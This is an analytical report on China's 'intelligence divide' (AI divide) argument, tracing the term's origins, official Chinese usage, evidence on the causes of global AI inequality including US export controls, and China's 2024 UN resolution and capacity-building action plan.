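# China's "intelligence divide" argument about global AI inequality

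## What "intelligence divide" means and where the term comes from

The intelligence divide (智能鸿沟, *zhìnéng hónggōu*) is the gap between countries in the ability to build, use, profit from and set rules for artificial intelligence (AI). A few countries, above all the United States and China, design the leading AI systems. Most others buy access to them or go without. Chinese officials and scholars use the term in diplomacy and academic writing, and many of them blame American dominance and exclusion for widening the gap. China has also made the divide a theme of its work at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024.

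Arguments about the divide tend to mix three questions that each need their own evidence: whether the gap exists, who causes it, and whether China's remedy would narrow it. Someone can accept that the gap is wide, doubt that Washington caused it, and still think Chinese training courses and free models would help.

### Some vocabulary

*Compute* means the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models. According to *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and Africa and Latin America together hold 3% of the world's AI compute.

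An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The owner of a *closed model* keeps those numbers private and offers access only through its own service. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and, with powerful enough computers, run it themselves.

*Export controls* are government limits on selling goods abroad. In this report, the term mainly refers to American limits on advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

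The *Global South* means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and China counts itself among them. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, a speech at the UN, Foreign Minister Wang Yi (2024) called China "an important player in global AI development" and offered help to "fellow developing countries". Both descriptions are defensible, and together they put China in the unusual position of arguing on behalf of countries with hardly any AI industry while its own companies compete with America's.

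*Capacity-building* is a UN term for helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to do something itself. Wang's examples for AI included data centres, language data, and workshops for officials and specialists.

### From the digital divide to a third stage

鸿沟 means a chasm, and Chinese writers had long used it in 数字鸿沟, the *digital divide*, meaning unequal access to the internet and unequal skill in using it. The older term always covered more than differences between countries. *Comparative Study on Focused Attention and Word Embedding of Digital Divide*, a Chinese preprint, defines it to include inequality among countries, regions, industries and groups of people.

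International researchers split the digital divide into levels. *Digital assistants* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a study of who uses and understands such software, treats access as the first level and use as the second. Some Chinese economists add a third, capability. *Multiple Digital Divides and Household Income Disparities* (Guo and Feng, 2024) separated the three in Chinese household survey data and found that closing the gaps in access and use was not enough to narrow income differences. Households also needed the ability to benefit from digital tools. The result concerns households within one country, but it shows why researchers stopped assuming that a connection alone would close the divide.

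A group at Zhejiang University around the internet scholars Fang Xingdong and Zhong Xiangming gives the stages version numbers. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, list them as follows:

- Digital Divide 1.0 is about access: can people get online?
- Digital Divide 2.0 is about skills: can people who are online use the internet effectively?
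- Digital Divide 3.0 is the intelligence divide, an inequality in computing power, algorithms, data, talent, organisational capability and the rules that govern AI.

The first two stages concern what a person can do. The third mostly concerns what a country or a company can do, so a country full of skilled internet users could still fall short. Cost helps explain why. The Chinese original, *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究* (2026), cites estimates of $78 million for the computing that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A government can close an access gap with cables and a skills gap with teachers, but neither would put the country among the developers of leading models.

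A country's position in the AI industry matters as well as its ability. According to Fang and colleagues, some countries invent models, set the interfaces and control the platforms, while others supply raw data and cheap labour for work such as data labelling and content moderation. Workers in the supplying countries may use AI every day but receive little of the profit. The report uses a separate term, the "rule divide", for the gap in who writes the regulations. Rich countries care most about competition with one another and the safety of the most advanced models, while many poorer countries would put farm yields, clinics and schools first but have less say in the rules.

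Fang's group also claims that the third stage differs in kind from the first two because it has more "exogeneity and opacity". Exogeneity means the causes lie largely outside the country that falls behind: global capital flows, geopolitical competition, technical standards and the companies that control platforms. Opacity means the inequality is hard to see because the technology looks neutral and nearly everyone appears to be using it.

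The evidence for opacity is suggestive, but it comes from firms. The group cites surveys in which the share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, while fewer than 5% of generative AI projects reached stable use with substantial financial returns. These figures indicate that wide adoption can hide narrow benefits within an economy, but they do not establish that it does so between countries.

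Exogeneity is a more troublesome part of the definition because it is a claim about who or what causes the gap. A reader who accepts the definition has already accepted part of the answer to the second question. It is also not obvious that outside forces are newly important. Poor countries did not control the capital, standards or platforms of the early internet either, and the group offers no measurement showing that their dependence has grown.

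The stages overlap, though the version numbers can also make it look as if one ends when the next begins. Brookings reports that across 15 African countries only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills. Most of that age group still faces Digital Divide 2.0 and now faces the third divide as well.

### Gaps between people, then between countries

The word 智能 means both "intelligence" and "smart". It appears in 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and 智能手机 (smartphone). So 智能鸿沟 can also mean a gap in the use of smart devices, and some Chinese writers used it that way before diplomats adopted it.

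The background to the term is China's domestic policy on the digital divide. *Policy Themes, Intergovernmental Relations, and Diffusion Changes of Digital Divide Governance*, a study of national policy documents from 2006 to 2022, traces three phases in that policy. The gap between city and countryside was a concern throughout, and by the end the core policies dealt with older people. China's State Council (2020), in a plan to help older people cope with smart technology, still called their difficulties a "digital divide". Two years later, Yao (2022), in *Study on Crossing Intelligence Gap and Building Wisdom Channel*, used the term 智能鸿沟 ("intelligence divide") for older people's difficulties with smartphones, and proposed combining universities for the elderly with community education to address them.

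Before China officially used the phrase "intelligence divide", people were already discussing the international gap in AI under the older name "digital divide". *Challenge of digital divide between North and South* (2019), an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, was about how AI, 5G and robotics might affect relations between rich and poor countries. According to Digital Watch's *The future of artificial intelligence and sustainable development* (2019), participants in a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum that November heard that poor infrastructure, weak capacity and limited access to technology were preventing developing countries from benefiting from AI.

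Generative AI, which produces text and images, brought the two lines together. Lin and Jia (2024), in *How AIGC shapes the "AI divide"*, proposed a slightly different term, 智能沟, which uses the plain word for a gap or ditch instead of "chasm". (AIGC, "AI-generated content", is a common Chinese label for generative AI.) They define it as a difference between countries, regions or individuals in their capability to use digital resources to take part in development, share in it and develop on their own terms.

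Lin and Jia's scheme has a technical side and a social side. The technical side consists of data, algorithms and computing power. They compare data to soil and algorithms to a plant's roots and stems. A model trained on little material in a given language will serve speakers of that language badly, even if its algorithms and computing power are good. The social side has two splits. The first is among ordinary users, who are separated by language barriers, paywalls, practical skill and willingness to learn. The second is between humans and machines. On the surface this means the difference between people and autonomous AI agents, but Lin and Jia think it comes down to a division between a minority of people who direct the technology because they control digital resources and a majority who do not.

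That idea is much wider than a gap between states, which is one layer among several. A pensioner in Shanghai, a ministry in Lusaka and most citizens of the United States could all be on the losing side. Lin and Jia do also have national concerns, since they write in the context of China's digital development and want the country to build a self-reliant innovation system.

Fang and Zhong published an article on generative AI and 智能鸿沟 in the sixth 2024 issue of Hunan Normal University's social science journal. Its title refers to digital inequality in "the intelligent age" and doesn't mention countries. Even the group's 2026 report, which is about the world order, starts with people. It lists four areas, taken from the media scholar Peng Lan, in which the divide grows: gaining and producing knowledge, making a living and protecting one's rights, having a public voice, and being able to reflect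 on and resist technology. The Chinese text describes these as gaps between groups of people, where the English version uses only the word "disparities".

Scholars have not settled on one term to succeed "digital divide." *Cognitive Divide*, a Chinese article, proposes 认知沟 for differences in thinking ability that arise once people have the technology. Sun and Li (2025), in *A Framework for Identifying the New Digital Divide*, add "new" to the old term. Hu, Yan and Zhu (2026), in *Measurement Methods for Intergenerational AI Divide*, use 人工智能鸿沟 ("artificial intelligence divide") and develop a scale to measure the gap between generations. The narrow meaning, a gap between countries, is used mainly in diplomacy.

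### How the term entered official language

The term "intelligence divide" had appeared in a major government text by 20 October 2023, when China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward. The term comes near the end of the Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in a paragraph on giving developing countries a larger voice in AI governance. The paragraph calls for cooperation with those countries and aid to them, to keep narrowing the intelligence divide and the gap in governance capacity (智能鸿沟和治理能力差距).

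Officials cannot have taken the phrase from Fang and Zhong's article, which appeared a year after the Initiative. Lin and Jia's manuscript reached its journal on 18 September 2023, about a month before the Initiative, but was not published until October 2024. Most likely several people made the same easy substitution of 智能 ("intelligence") for 数字 ("digital") at about the same time.

The Initiative also objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", but in a different paragraph, and it does not present them as the cause of the divide. It calls for closing the divide through aid and cooperation.

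China (2025) later submitted the Initiative and two subsequent plans to a UN commission in both languages, which makes the official wording easy to compare:

| Document | Chinese wording | Literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 弥合智能鸿沟和治理能力差距 | bridge the intelligence divide and the gap in governance capacity | "bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity" |
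| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | 弥合数字和智能鸿沟 | bridge the digital and intelligence divides | "bridge the AI and digital divides" |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 弥合智能鸿沟 | bridge the intelligence divide | "bridge the AI divide" |

The English version of the Initiative never uses "divide" to mean a gap, because the translators rendered two Chinese nouns as the single word "gap". By September 2024 the phrase had moved from a late paragraph to the opening words of a plan, in a sentence that also names the Global South as the main beneficiary.

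The 2025 plan uses 智能鸿沟 at the end of a sentence about public AI literacy and the rights of women and children, but uses the older term "digital divide" in the clause about helping developing countries catch up. Official Chinese therefore still uses the phrase in its broader, social sense too, and whether it refers to a divide between states depends on the surrounding sentence.

### "AI divide" or "intelligence divide"?

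"AI divide" is the usual official English term, but officials do not use it consistently. It appears in the title of Wang's speech of 25 September 2024, but the English account of the same meeting by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024), uses "the digital and intelligence divide".

Research institutes also vary in the term they use. Fang and colleagues write "AI divide" nearly throughout and "intelligence gap" once in their April 2026 report, published under a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Two months later, World Internet Conference (2026) publicised a study from another institution, Zhejiang Lab, whose English title includes "Global Intelligence Divide". The Chinese wording varies too. When Fudan University reposted Yang (2026), *Experts praise Beijing's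 role in bridging global AI divide*, an English newspaper article, its Chinese introduction used the longer 人工智能鸿沟.

"AI divide" is the safer translation because it names a technology. "Intelligence divide" can sound to an English reader like a claim about how clever different nations are, or about espionage. The literal version also lends itself to larger claims. The World Internet Conference summary describes an inequality in "access to intelligence itself" and an emerging "intelligence hierarchy", phrases that would lose much of their force with "AI" in them. But the specific issues it lists are familiar: computing power, closed models and the concentration of talent. The literal translation is still useful for distinguishing the Chinese concept, which has its own history, from the general English phrase.

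That general phrase is widely used outside China. Brookings uses "global AI divide" in a headline and describes much the same thing as the Zhejiang group, including the complaint that poorer countries are "rule-takers". It cites an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness, scored from 0 to 1, on which advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. It also cites a Microsoft report that 24.7% of the working-age population in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. The United Nations has also reported that the South lags far behind in adoption, as Yang notes in the state-run *China Daily*. Fang and colleagues rely on sources from outside China to show that the gap exists, including the IMF index, a World Bank count of supercomputers and a *New York Times* investigation of where the data centres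 are.

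## The Chinese argument: who causes the gap, and does the evidence agree?

Chinese and Western sources largely agree that the gap exists but disagree about its cause. The Chinese argument is that an early lead in AI produces further advantages for whoever holds it, and that certain governments, above all the American one, stop others from catching up. The evidence for the first claim, which is economic, is much better than for the second, which is political.

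### How a lead could become permanent

The argument begins with compute. Training a leading model takes specialised chips, huge data centres and uninterrupted power, which only a few states and companies can afford. Those companies often keep their models closed, so outsiders can use them but can't learn how to build them. Researchers then go where the chips and money are. The World Internet Conference, summarising a study from Zhejiang Lab, describes a cycle in which capital attracts talent, talent attracts innovation, and innovation attracts more capital.

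A latecomer has to buy the AI it cannot make, and it usually pays by the token, a small chunk of text that a model processes. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao Xu et al., 2026), points out that software built mainly for English breaks Thai, Swahili or Amharic into many more tokens. A company working in one of those languages may need several times as many tokens as an English-speaking customer to express the same content. Switching suppliers also gets harder with every system the company builds on its first supplier's AI. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan researcher, told Yang that the South could end up supplying the data while the gains stay in the North.

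Countries that depend on foreign AI products can come to depend on foreign rules as well. Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that countries with the money and the leading companies can more easily turn those companies' safety practices, tests and compliance tools into de facto standards.

In the past, late-developing countries could catch up gradually through industrialisation and technology transfer. The Zhejiang Lab study warns that AI may leave less time for this. Other Chinese authors add that rich countries are blocking catch-up altogether by limiting exports of the best chips and forming exclusive technology alliances. According to Fang and colleagues, countries in the Global South risk being marginalised if they ignore AI and may face an embargo at any time if they pursue it.

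This is a serious argument, and most of it doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. A lead could compound in this way without export controls, whichever country was ahead, including China. Only the claim about shutting the route depends on what a government chose to do.

### Three versions of the argument

The Zhejiang Lab study, *Evolution Trends, Multidimensional Impacts and Cooperative Governance Paths*, has the simplest version of the argument. It attributes the gap to three economic forces (computing power, closed models and the concentration of talent), and its summary mentions neither export controls nor the United States. In its abstract, however, the study criticises "developed nations" for dominating the agenda on AI governance. Its most unusual point is that developing countries often suffer much of the environmental damage from chips and data centres while earning little from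 the industry.

Fang and colleagues describe the divide much more broadly, in six dimensions: how ready countries are for AI, which companies profit from it, who has computing infrastructure, whose data and languages the models represent, what happens to jobs, and who writes the rules. They see an "impossible trinity" of technology, capital and politics underlying these dimensions.

Economists use that phrase for three goals of which a country can have only two at once: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy. Fang's group uses it more loosely: high training costs keep out nearly everyone, investors reward closed systems and captive customers, and governments protect the resulting monopolies in the name of national security. The report describes a vicious circle more than a trilemma, because it never shows that the world could have any two of the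 three without the third.

In this version, politics is the main cause of the gap but has the least evidence behind it. For technology and capital, the report gives training costs and investment totals. It also claims that the "weaponization" of AI, including export controls and exclusive alliances, has had "catastrophic global consequences", but it gives no figures for this and cites only two earlier articles by Fang and co-authors. The English report's wording, "capital concentration" and "geopolitical constraints", is milder than that of the World Internet Conference's short announcement, which has "capital monopoly, and geopolitical walls". The Chinese original also uses the word for monopoly.

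Cai and Guan, writing at Fudan in July 2026, are the most careful of the three. They describe four asymmetries:

- infrastructure, meaning data centres, chips, power and networks;
- capital and models;
- "regulatory spillover", the pressure that one power's rules put on other countries;
- influence in international organisations.

They don't treat these as created by the United States alone. In their account, the European Union, the United States and China all extend their rules abroad. They list Huawei and Alibaba alongside Google and Microsoft as companies that bring investment but also make customers dependent on them.

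Cai and Guan also argue that countries in the Global South face different problems and do not form a single bloc. More than 95% of people use the internet in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, compared with about 41% in Nigeria, 35% in Kenya and 32% in Rwanda. India can use its large market to influence AI rules, while Pacific island states mostly borrow templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies. They criticise "Southern romanticism", which supports giving developing countries a voice but overlooks how much their abilities and interests differ.

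Cai and Guan also disagree with Fang's group about how new the problem is, seeing it as an "intensified iteration" of the old digital divide rather than a new stage. If they are right, much of the AI gap is an old gap in electricity, internet connections and education, which recent American chip policy cannot have created.

### Who gets the blame

Chinese leaders tend not to name the countries they accuse. In his 2024 speech at the UN, Wang urged countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and warned against AI becoming "a tool for maintaining hegemony". He did not say whose hegemony he meant, but Chinese diplomats often use the word for American dominance.

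Premier Li Qiang was only slightly more direct at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He named no countries, as Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) noted. English accounts word his warning differently, but the sense is the same. Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports that he warned of an "exclusive game" open to only a handful of states and firms. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) translates the phrase as "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", and gives the cause as "technological monopolies, controls and blockage".

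"A few countries" is an awkward phrase for a Chinese premier because China is one of them. At the same conference a year later, President Xi Jinping said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that the world should prevent a "new historical injustice". He also objected to placing one country's security above that of others. He mentioned the United States only as the site of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. This may read too much into a metaphor, but "a single country" leaves China out of the accusation, while "a few countries" does not.

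Scholars are blunter, though they usually accuse a group of countries of "monopoly". *“全球南方”在数字地缘政治中的协同实践研究* (Lü and Che, 2025), an article from Beijing Normal University's School of Marxism, accuses "Western countries" of technological monopoly and data exploitation. It says the West has turned the Global South into a data "raw-materials factory" and a testing ground for algorithms. *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a report on cooperation among the BRICS countries, has a heading about escaping the "technological stranglehold" of developed countries and their monopoly over rules. Fang's group names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as companies that lock customers in, but attributes export controls to "developed countries".

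Chinese scholars who do name the United States make a narrower charge. *大国博弈下的人工智能不平等* (2025), an article on AI inequality and great-power rivalry, says in its abstract that Washington uses its technological superiority to pursue "America First". It lists data monopolisation as a separate problem, without blaming any country for it.

Yao Xu and colleagues have the best evidence of intent because it comes from the US government itself. They cite a 2024 announcement in which the Commerce Department described its chip policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a limited set of technologies. One stated objective was to restrict certain countries' ability to develop advanced AI. The main target was China, whose military use of the technology worries American officials. Evidence that the US meant to hold back China doesn't show that it meant to hold back countries such as Kenya,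 though the policy could still harm them unintentionally.

### One dominant country or two?

The central objection to the Chinese account is that AI is concentrated in two countries, one of which is China. The figures support this for some resources but not for others. The figures below are taken from Cai and Guan, except the model counts, which are from Yao Xu and colleagues. The investment and model figures come originally from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and the data-centre counts from the website Data Center Map.

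| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | UK $5.9 billion; world total $344.7 billion |
| Notable AI models released, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe 3 |
| Data centres | about 4,440 | about 370 | Germany and UK about 500 each; all of Africa about 260 |

The United States received 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, and China received less than 4%. The gap is growing. Fang and colleagues give 2024 figures of $109.1 billion for the United States and $9.3 billion for China, a ratio of about 12 to 1. In 2025 the ratio was 23 to 1. These figures probably understate China's effort because they exclude state funding.

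Similarly, the American company Nvidia controls about 85% of the world market for the graphics processors that train leading models, according to *AI竞争胜负看基建而非模型* (Capri, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*. Capri argues that cheap Chinese models have distracted people from American control of the underlying infrastructure, including cloud services and servers. An American source, Meridian's *Betting on Billions of Builders*, also describes compute as increasingly in the hands of a few giant cloud companies, "mostly American".

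The objection is much stronger for finished models. China released five times as many notable models as Europe in 2024, and it remained one of the two leading producers in 2025.

The data on compute by country are poor. A count of data centres gives a small server hall the same weight as a vast AI campus, which is why China ranks behind Germany. Cai and Guan also give a second figure for the United States, from Stanford, of more than 5,400. Yao Xu and colleagues use the November 2025 ranking of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, of which North America had 190, Europe 153, Asia 141 and the rest of the world 16. These regional totals don't show China's share separately. Xu and colleagues also cite UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which found high-performance computing and advanced data centres mainly in the United States, China, Japan and the European Union.

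Another problem is that the World Bank still classed China as an upper-middle-income country when it published its report in November 2025. Fang's group uses the Bank's data to show that high-income countries own the vast majority of the top supercomputers. It also reports that the United States has hundreds to tens of thousands of times as many secure internet servers per person as typical middle- and low-income countries. Under the Bank's classification, a comparison between rich and poor countries counts China's machines with those of the poor countries. This hides one of the main owners of compute and makes other developing countries look better equipped than they are.

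Private capital and advanced chips each have close to one dominant country, while models have two. Cai and Guan's scale of capability for the Global South has no "high" category because, within the South, "virtually no country approaches the United States or China" across the full range of resources. They thus concede that China stands with the United States, well above the countries it speaks for.

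### What export controls can and cannot explain

The main American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment date from October 2022, and Washington updated them a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework and suspended enforcement, according to the Chinese text of Cai and Guan's report.

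Washington dropped the tiers but kept its controls on China. Cai and Guan count the successive rounds of chip controls among the few American AI policies that have survived a change of president. Washington now also promotes sales, and The Express Tribune's *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?* describes a plan to export "full-stack" American AI, from chips to applications, to allies and partners. For many countries, the more immediate risk in 2026 may be depending on American products rather than being denied them.

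Controls can explain much of China's own position. Li called the "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" a bottleneck. The controls may also hurt third countries that have the money and electricity to build large data centres. Yao Xu and colleagues write that such countries face disrupted supply chains and pressure to choose sides, though they give no figures for cancelled projects or lost sales. The short-lived tier system best illustrates the worry, because it showed that Washington could try to ration chips for most of the world. A government planning a ten-year investment cannot be sure that a later president won't try again.

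But export controls explain much less of the gap for the poorest countries. Only about 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones. Cai and Guan observe that a country's ability to build a data centre may depend first on whether it can supply the electricity. Even Fang's group, which criticises export controls much more strongly, lists unstable grids, expensive finance and weak infrastructure among the reasons many countries cannot run large data centres.

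The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building* (2025) sorts countries into five levels of AI maturity, from 0 to 4. Level 0 countries have unreliable power and connections, hardly any experts and few usable datasets. Countries at Levels 0 and 1 find it extremely hard to attract private investment because the likely returns are too low for the risk. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

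The report estimates that an initial fund of $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from Level 0 towards Level 1 within two to four years. Even $3 billion is only about 1% of American private AI investment in 2025. The fund would buy basic skills, data and computing, but far too little to train a leading model. Still, the estimate suggests that money is the first thing these countries lack. The report does not discuss export controls. This omission is weak evidence on its own, because the report is about finance, but every obstacle it lists would remain if the United States lifted all its controls.

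Skilled people are scarce partly because many emigrate. Yao Xu and colleagues cite studies finding that about a third of the computer science graduates trained in Africa each year eventually leave to work in developed economies. American wages and research budgets may well attract some of them, so the United States can contribute to the gap without any policy of exclusion.

A rough comparison between Europe and China shows that access to chips is not enough to create a leading AI industry. European companies have had far better access to American chips than Chinese companies, yet Europe produced three notable models in 2024 to China's 15. Britain attracted less than half as much private AI investment as China in 2025. China's size and state support make the comparison unfair, but most developing countries lack those advantages too.

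DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Fang's group presents as a way out of the divide, also complicates the argument. Dawn reported that in January 2025 the company unveiled a model that matched top American systems while using less powerful chips. Controls had therefore not stopped China from building competitive models. But this is weak evidence about countries without China's engineers, money and domestic market, which might fail with or without controls.

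### China's reply, and what would settle the question

The usual Chinese reply to the "two countries" objection is that China belongs with the developing world. *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) calls it a "natural member" of the Global South. China can also say that it has itself been excluded, and that it offers to share its models and experience. The reply has some force as a statement of political sympathy, but it doesn't change China's share of the world's models, and by offering to share them China acknowledges that it has them.

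Cai and Guan's work supports a better reply, though they do not put it this way. If the Global South is divided, its difficulties have different causes in different countries. Lack of electricity and finance may hold Rwanda back, while India, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates could plausibly use advanced chips in much larger numbers if they were sure of getting them. The claim about export controls would then be roughly right for a small group of ambitious middle powers and mostly wrong for the poorest countries, which feature most prominently in speeches about the divide.

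Another view is that the rivalry between the United States and China is itself to blame for the gap. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind* summarises a February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Winter-Levy and Leicht. According to this summary, countries that align with either power may gain access to AI, but they become less independent. Chinese cloud contracts could then be one of the causes, along with American chip rules.

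None of these works measures how much each cause contributes. Export licence records would help if they showed how often the United States refused or delayed chip orders from countries other than China, and how large those orders were. Researchers could also compare countries with similar incomes and power grids that the United States placed in different export-control tiers in January 2025, and check whether their chip purchases and data-centre plans diverged. If chips in poor countries sit idle for lack of electricity or engineers, export controls are not the main constraint there.

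Prices matter too, but it is unclear whether American controls raise or lower them. Excluding Chinese buyers might leave more American chips for everyone else, but splitting the supply chain in two might make all chips more expensive. Countries could also use Chinese chips instead. The Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud already runs AI infrastructure on them, according to Yao Xu and colleagues. If many countries can do the same at a reasonable price, American controls will be much less able to shut them out of AI.

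## How China used the argument at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats left out most of the blame when they took the argument to the UN. They asked other governments to support a resolution saying that the gap exists and that poorer countries need help closing it. The United States co-sponsored the resolution, and no government forced a vote. China then treated the agreement as a mandate for its own workshops, plans and, eventually, a new international organisation.

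### A resolution the United States co-sponsored

On 25 June 2024 China and 27 other countries submitted a draft resolution on artificial intelligence to the UN General Assembly. Zambia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Cuba and Iran were among the first sponsors, but the United States was not. Six days later the Assembly adopted the draft without a vote as Resolution 78/311. By then more than 140 of the Assembly's 193 members had signed on as sponsors, including the United States, as Razdan reported in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. Wang later put the total at 143.

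Governments could easily support the resolution because it is not binding. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called it "largely symbolic". It also covers only civilian AI, which probably made agreement easier, given American worries about China's military use of AI.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave two reasons for the resolution. He said that the AI gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening, and that the UN should have the central role in governing the technology because it was the "most inclusive international forum". According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Fu also thanked the United States for its "positive role".

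The same day, Fu criticized a rule the US Treasury had just proposed to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He called the proposal "sanctions", asked Washington to drop it, and said such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution called for.

The Treasury's rule concerned American investment in China, and it is hard to see how it would have hurt Zambia or Laos. Fu was using a resolution about helping developing countries to argue China's side in a dispute with the United States, the other leading AI power.

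### What the Assembly had already agreed

The UN General Assembly had already committed to closing the AI divide in Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which it adopted on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. The United States led that effort, and China joined the co-sponsors at the last minute, according to Bloomberg. The resolution's first numbered paragraph is a commitment to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The first paragraph of China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), opens with the same words.

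| Subject | US-led Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | China-led Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The divide | Recognises "existing" AI divides | Notes "with concern" that AI divides "continue to widen" |
| Developing countries | They face "unique challenges" in keeping pace | Same phrase, plus a call to help them so that they are not "further left behind" |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | Same phrase |
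| Open source | Encourages research into its role in bridging divides | Notes its benefits and its "potential risks", and encourages states to consider both |
| Human rights | Calls on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights, but there is no specific call to stop using such systems |

The March resolution is largely about making AI safe and trustworthy, and help for developing countries is one part of it. China's July resolution differs mainly in making that help its whole purpose. It also goes into more detail about training centres, joint laboratories and national strategies.

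China kept the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and much of its definition. The March definition includes "privacy preserving" in its list of qualities, but the July resolution (78/311) leaves it out and doesn't use the word "privacy" anywhere. The omission may not mean much, because the July resolution reaffirms the March one as a whole.

### What each side could take from the text

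The sixth paragraph is the most useful to China because it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. It doesn't mention developing countries, so Fu could apply it to American limits on investment in China.

In a preamble sentence that may be aimed at the same target, the Assembly notes with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. The preamble of the March resolution has no similar sentence. This one looks like a softer version of the objection to "unilateral coercive measures" in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The United States could accept it because it considers its own controls lawful.

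China also gained from the way the Assembly described donors. The resolution encourages help from developed countries and from "developing countries in a position to do so". China can therefore act as a donor and still count itself as a developing country.

Other clauses limit what a developing country can demand. Technology transfer has to be on mutually agreed terms, so the owner of a technology can refuse or name a price. The clause on equal opportunities in AI also includes respect for intellectual property. The references to human rights, and to divides *within* countries, mean that governments also have obligations to their own people. The wording did not change between 25 June and 1 July, so the negotiators must have settled these compromises before China submitted the draft.

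The resolution doesn't name any country or company as a cause of the divide, and it doesn't mention monopoly, hegemony or export controls. The only cause it spells out is a lack of digital connections and skills in many developing countries. For the poorest countries, that explanation is better supported by evidence than American exclusion. The resolution's adoption without a vote therefore shows that governments agree there is a gap, but not that they accept China's account of who is responsible.

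The resolution encourages more financing, but it doesn't specify an amount or commit anyone to pay. Its firmest demand is for the Secretary-General to report on the challenges facing developing countries, and the UN had to produce that report "within existing resources".

### The 2024 Action Plan

Wang announced China's own plan twelve weeks later, on 25 September 2024. The opening sentence of *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the divide first and calls for full implementation of Resolution 78/311. Like the resolution, the plan doesn't blame anyone for the divide.

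The plan has five goals. The first is to connect AI and digital infrastructure around the world, and the second is to spread the use of AI in industry, farming and environmental work. The third is to train people and teach the public about AI. The fourth is to make data secure, diverse and able to cross borders lawfully. The fifth is to keep AI safe and controllable, with UN-based standards that take account of developing countries' interests.

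Ten actions follow. Most are offers to cooperate, and they vary in how easily an outsider could check them:

| Action | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Develop AI infrastructure and joint laboratories | Facilities opened |
| Cooperate on AI models, their uses and supply chains | Joint projects |
| Use AI for climate, green development and biodiversity | Little that is specific |
| Establish a platform for capacity-building and build open-source communities | Whether the platform exists |
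| Hold short and medium-term training programmes and share teaching resources | Programmes held and people trained |
| Hold workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries | Ten by the end of 2025 |
| Promote public AI literacy and the digital rights of women and children | Little that is specific |
| Develop language and data resources | Datasets released |
| Improve data infrastructure | Little that is specific |
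| Share policies and methods for testing and regulating AI | Exchanges held |

Of the ten actions, only the workshops have both a number and a deadline. Nine of the ten begin with a statement that China or its government "is ready to" do something. This wording does not commit China to build a joint laboratory, for example, by any particular date.

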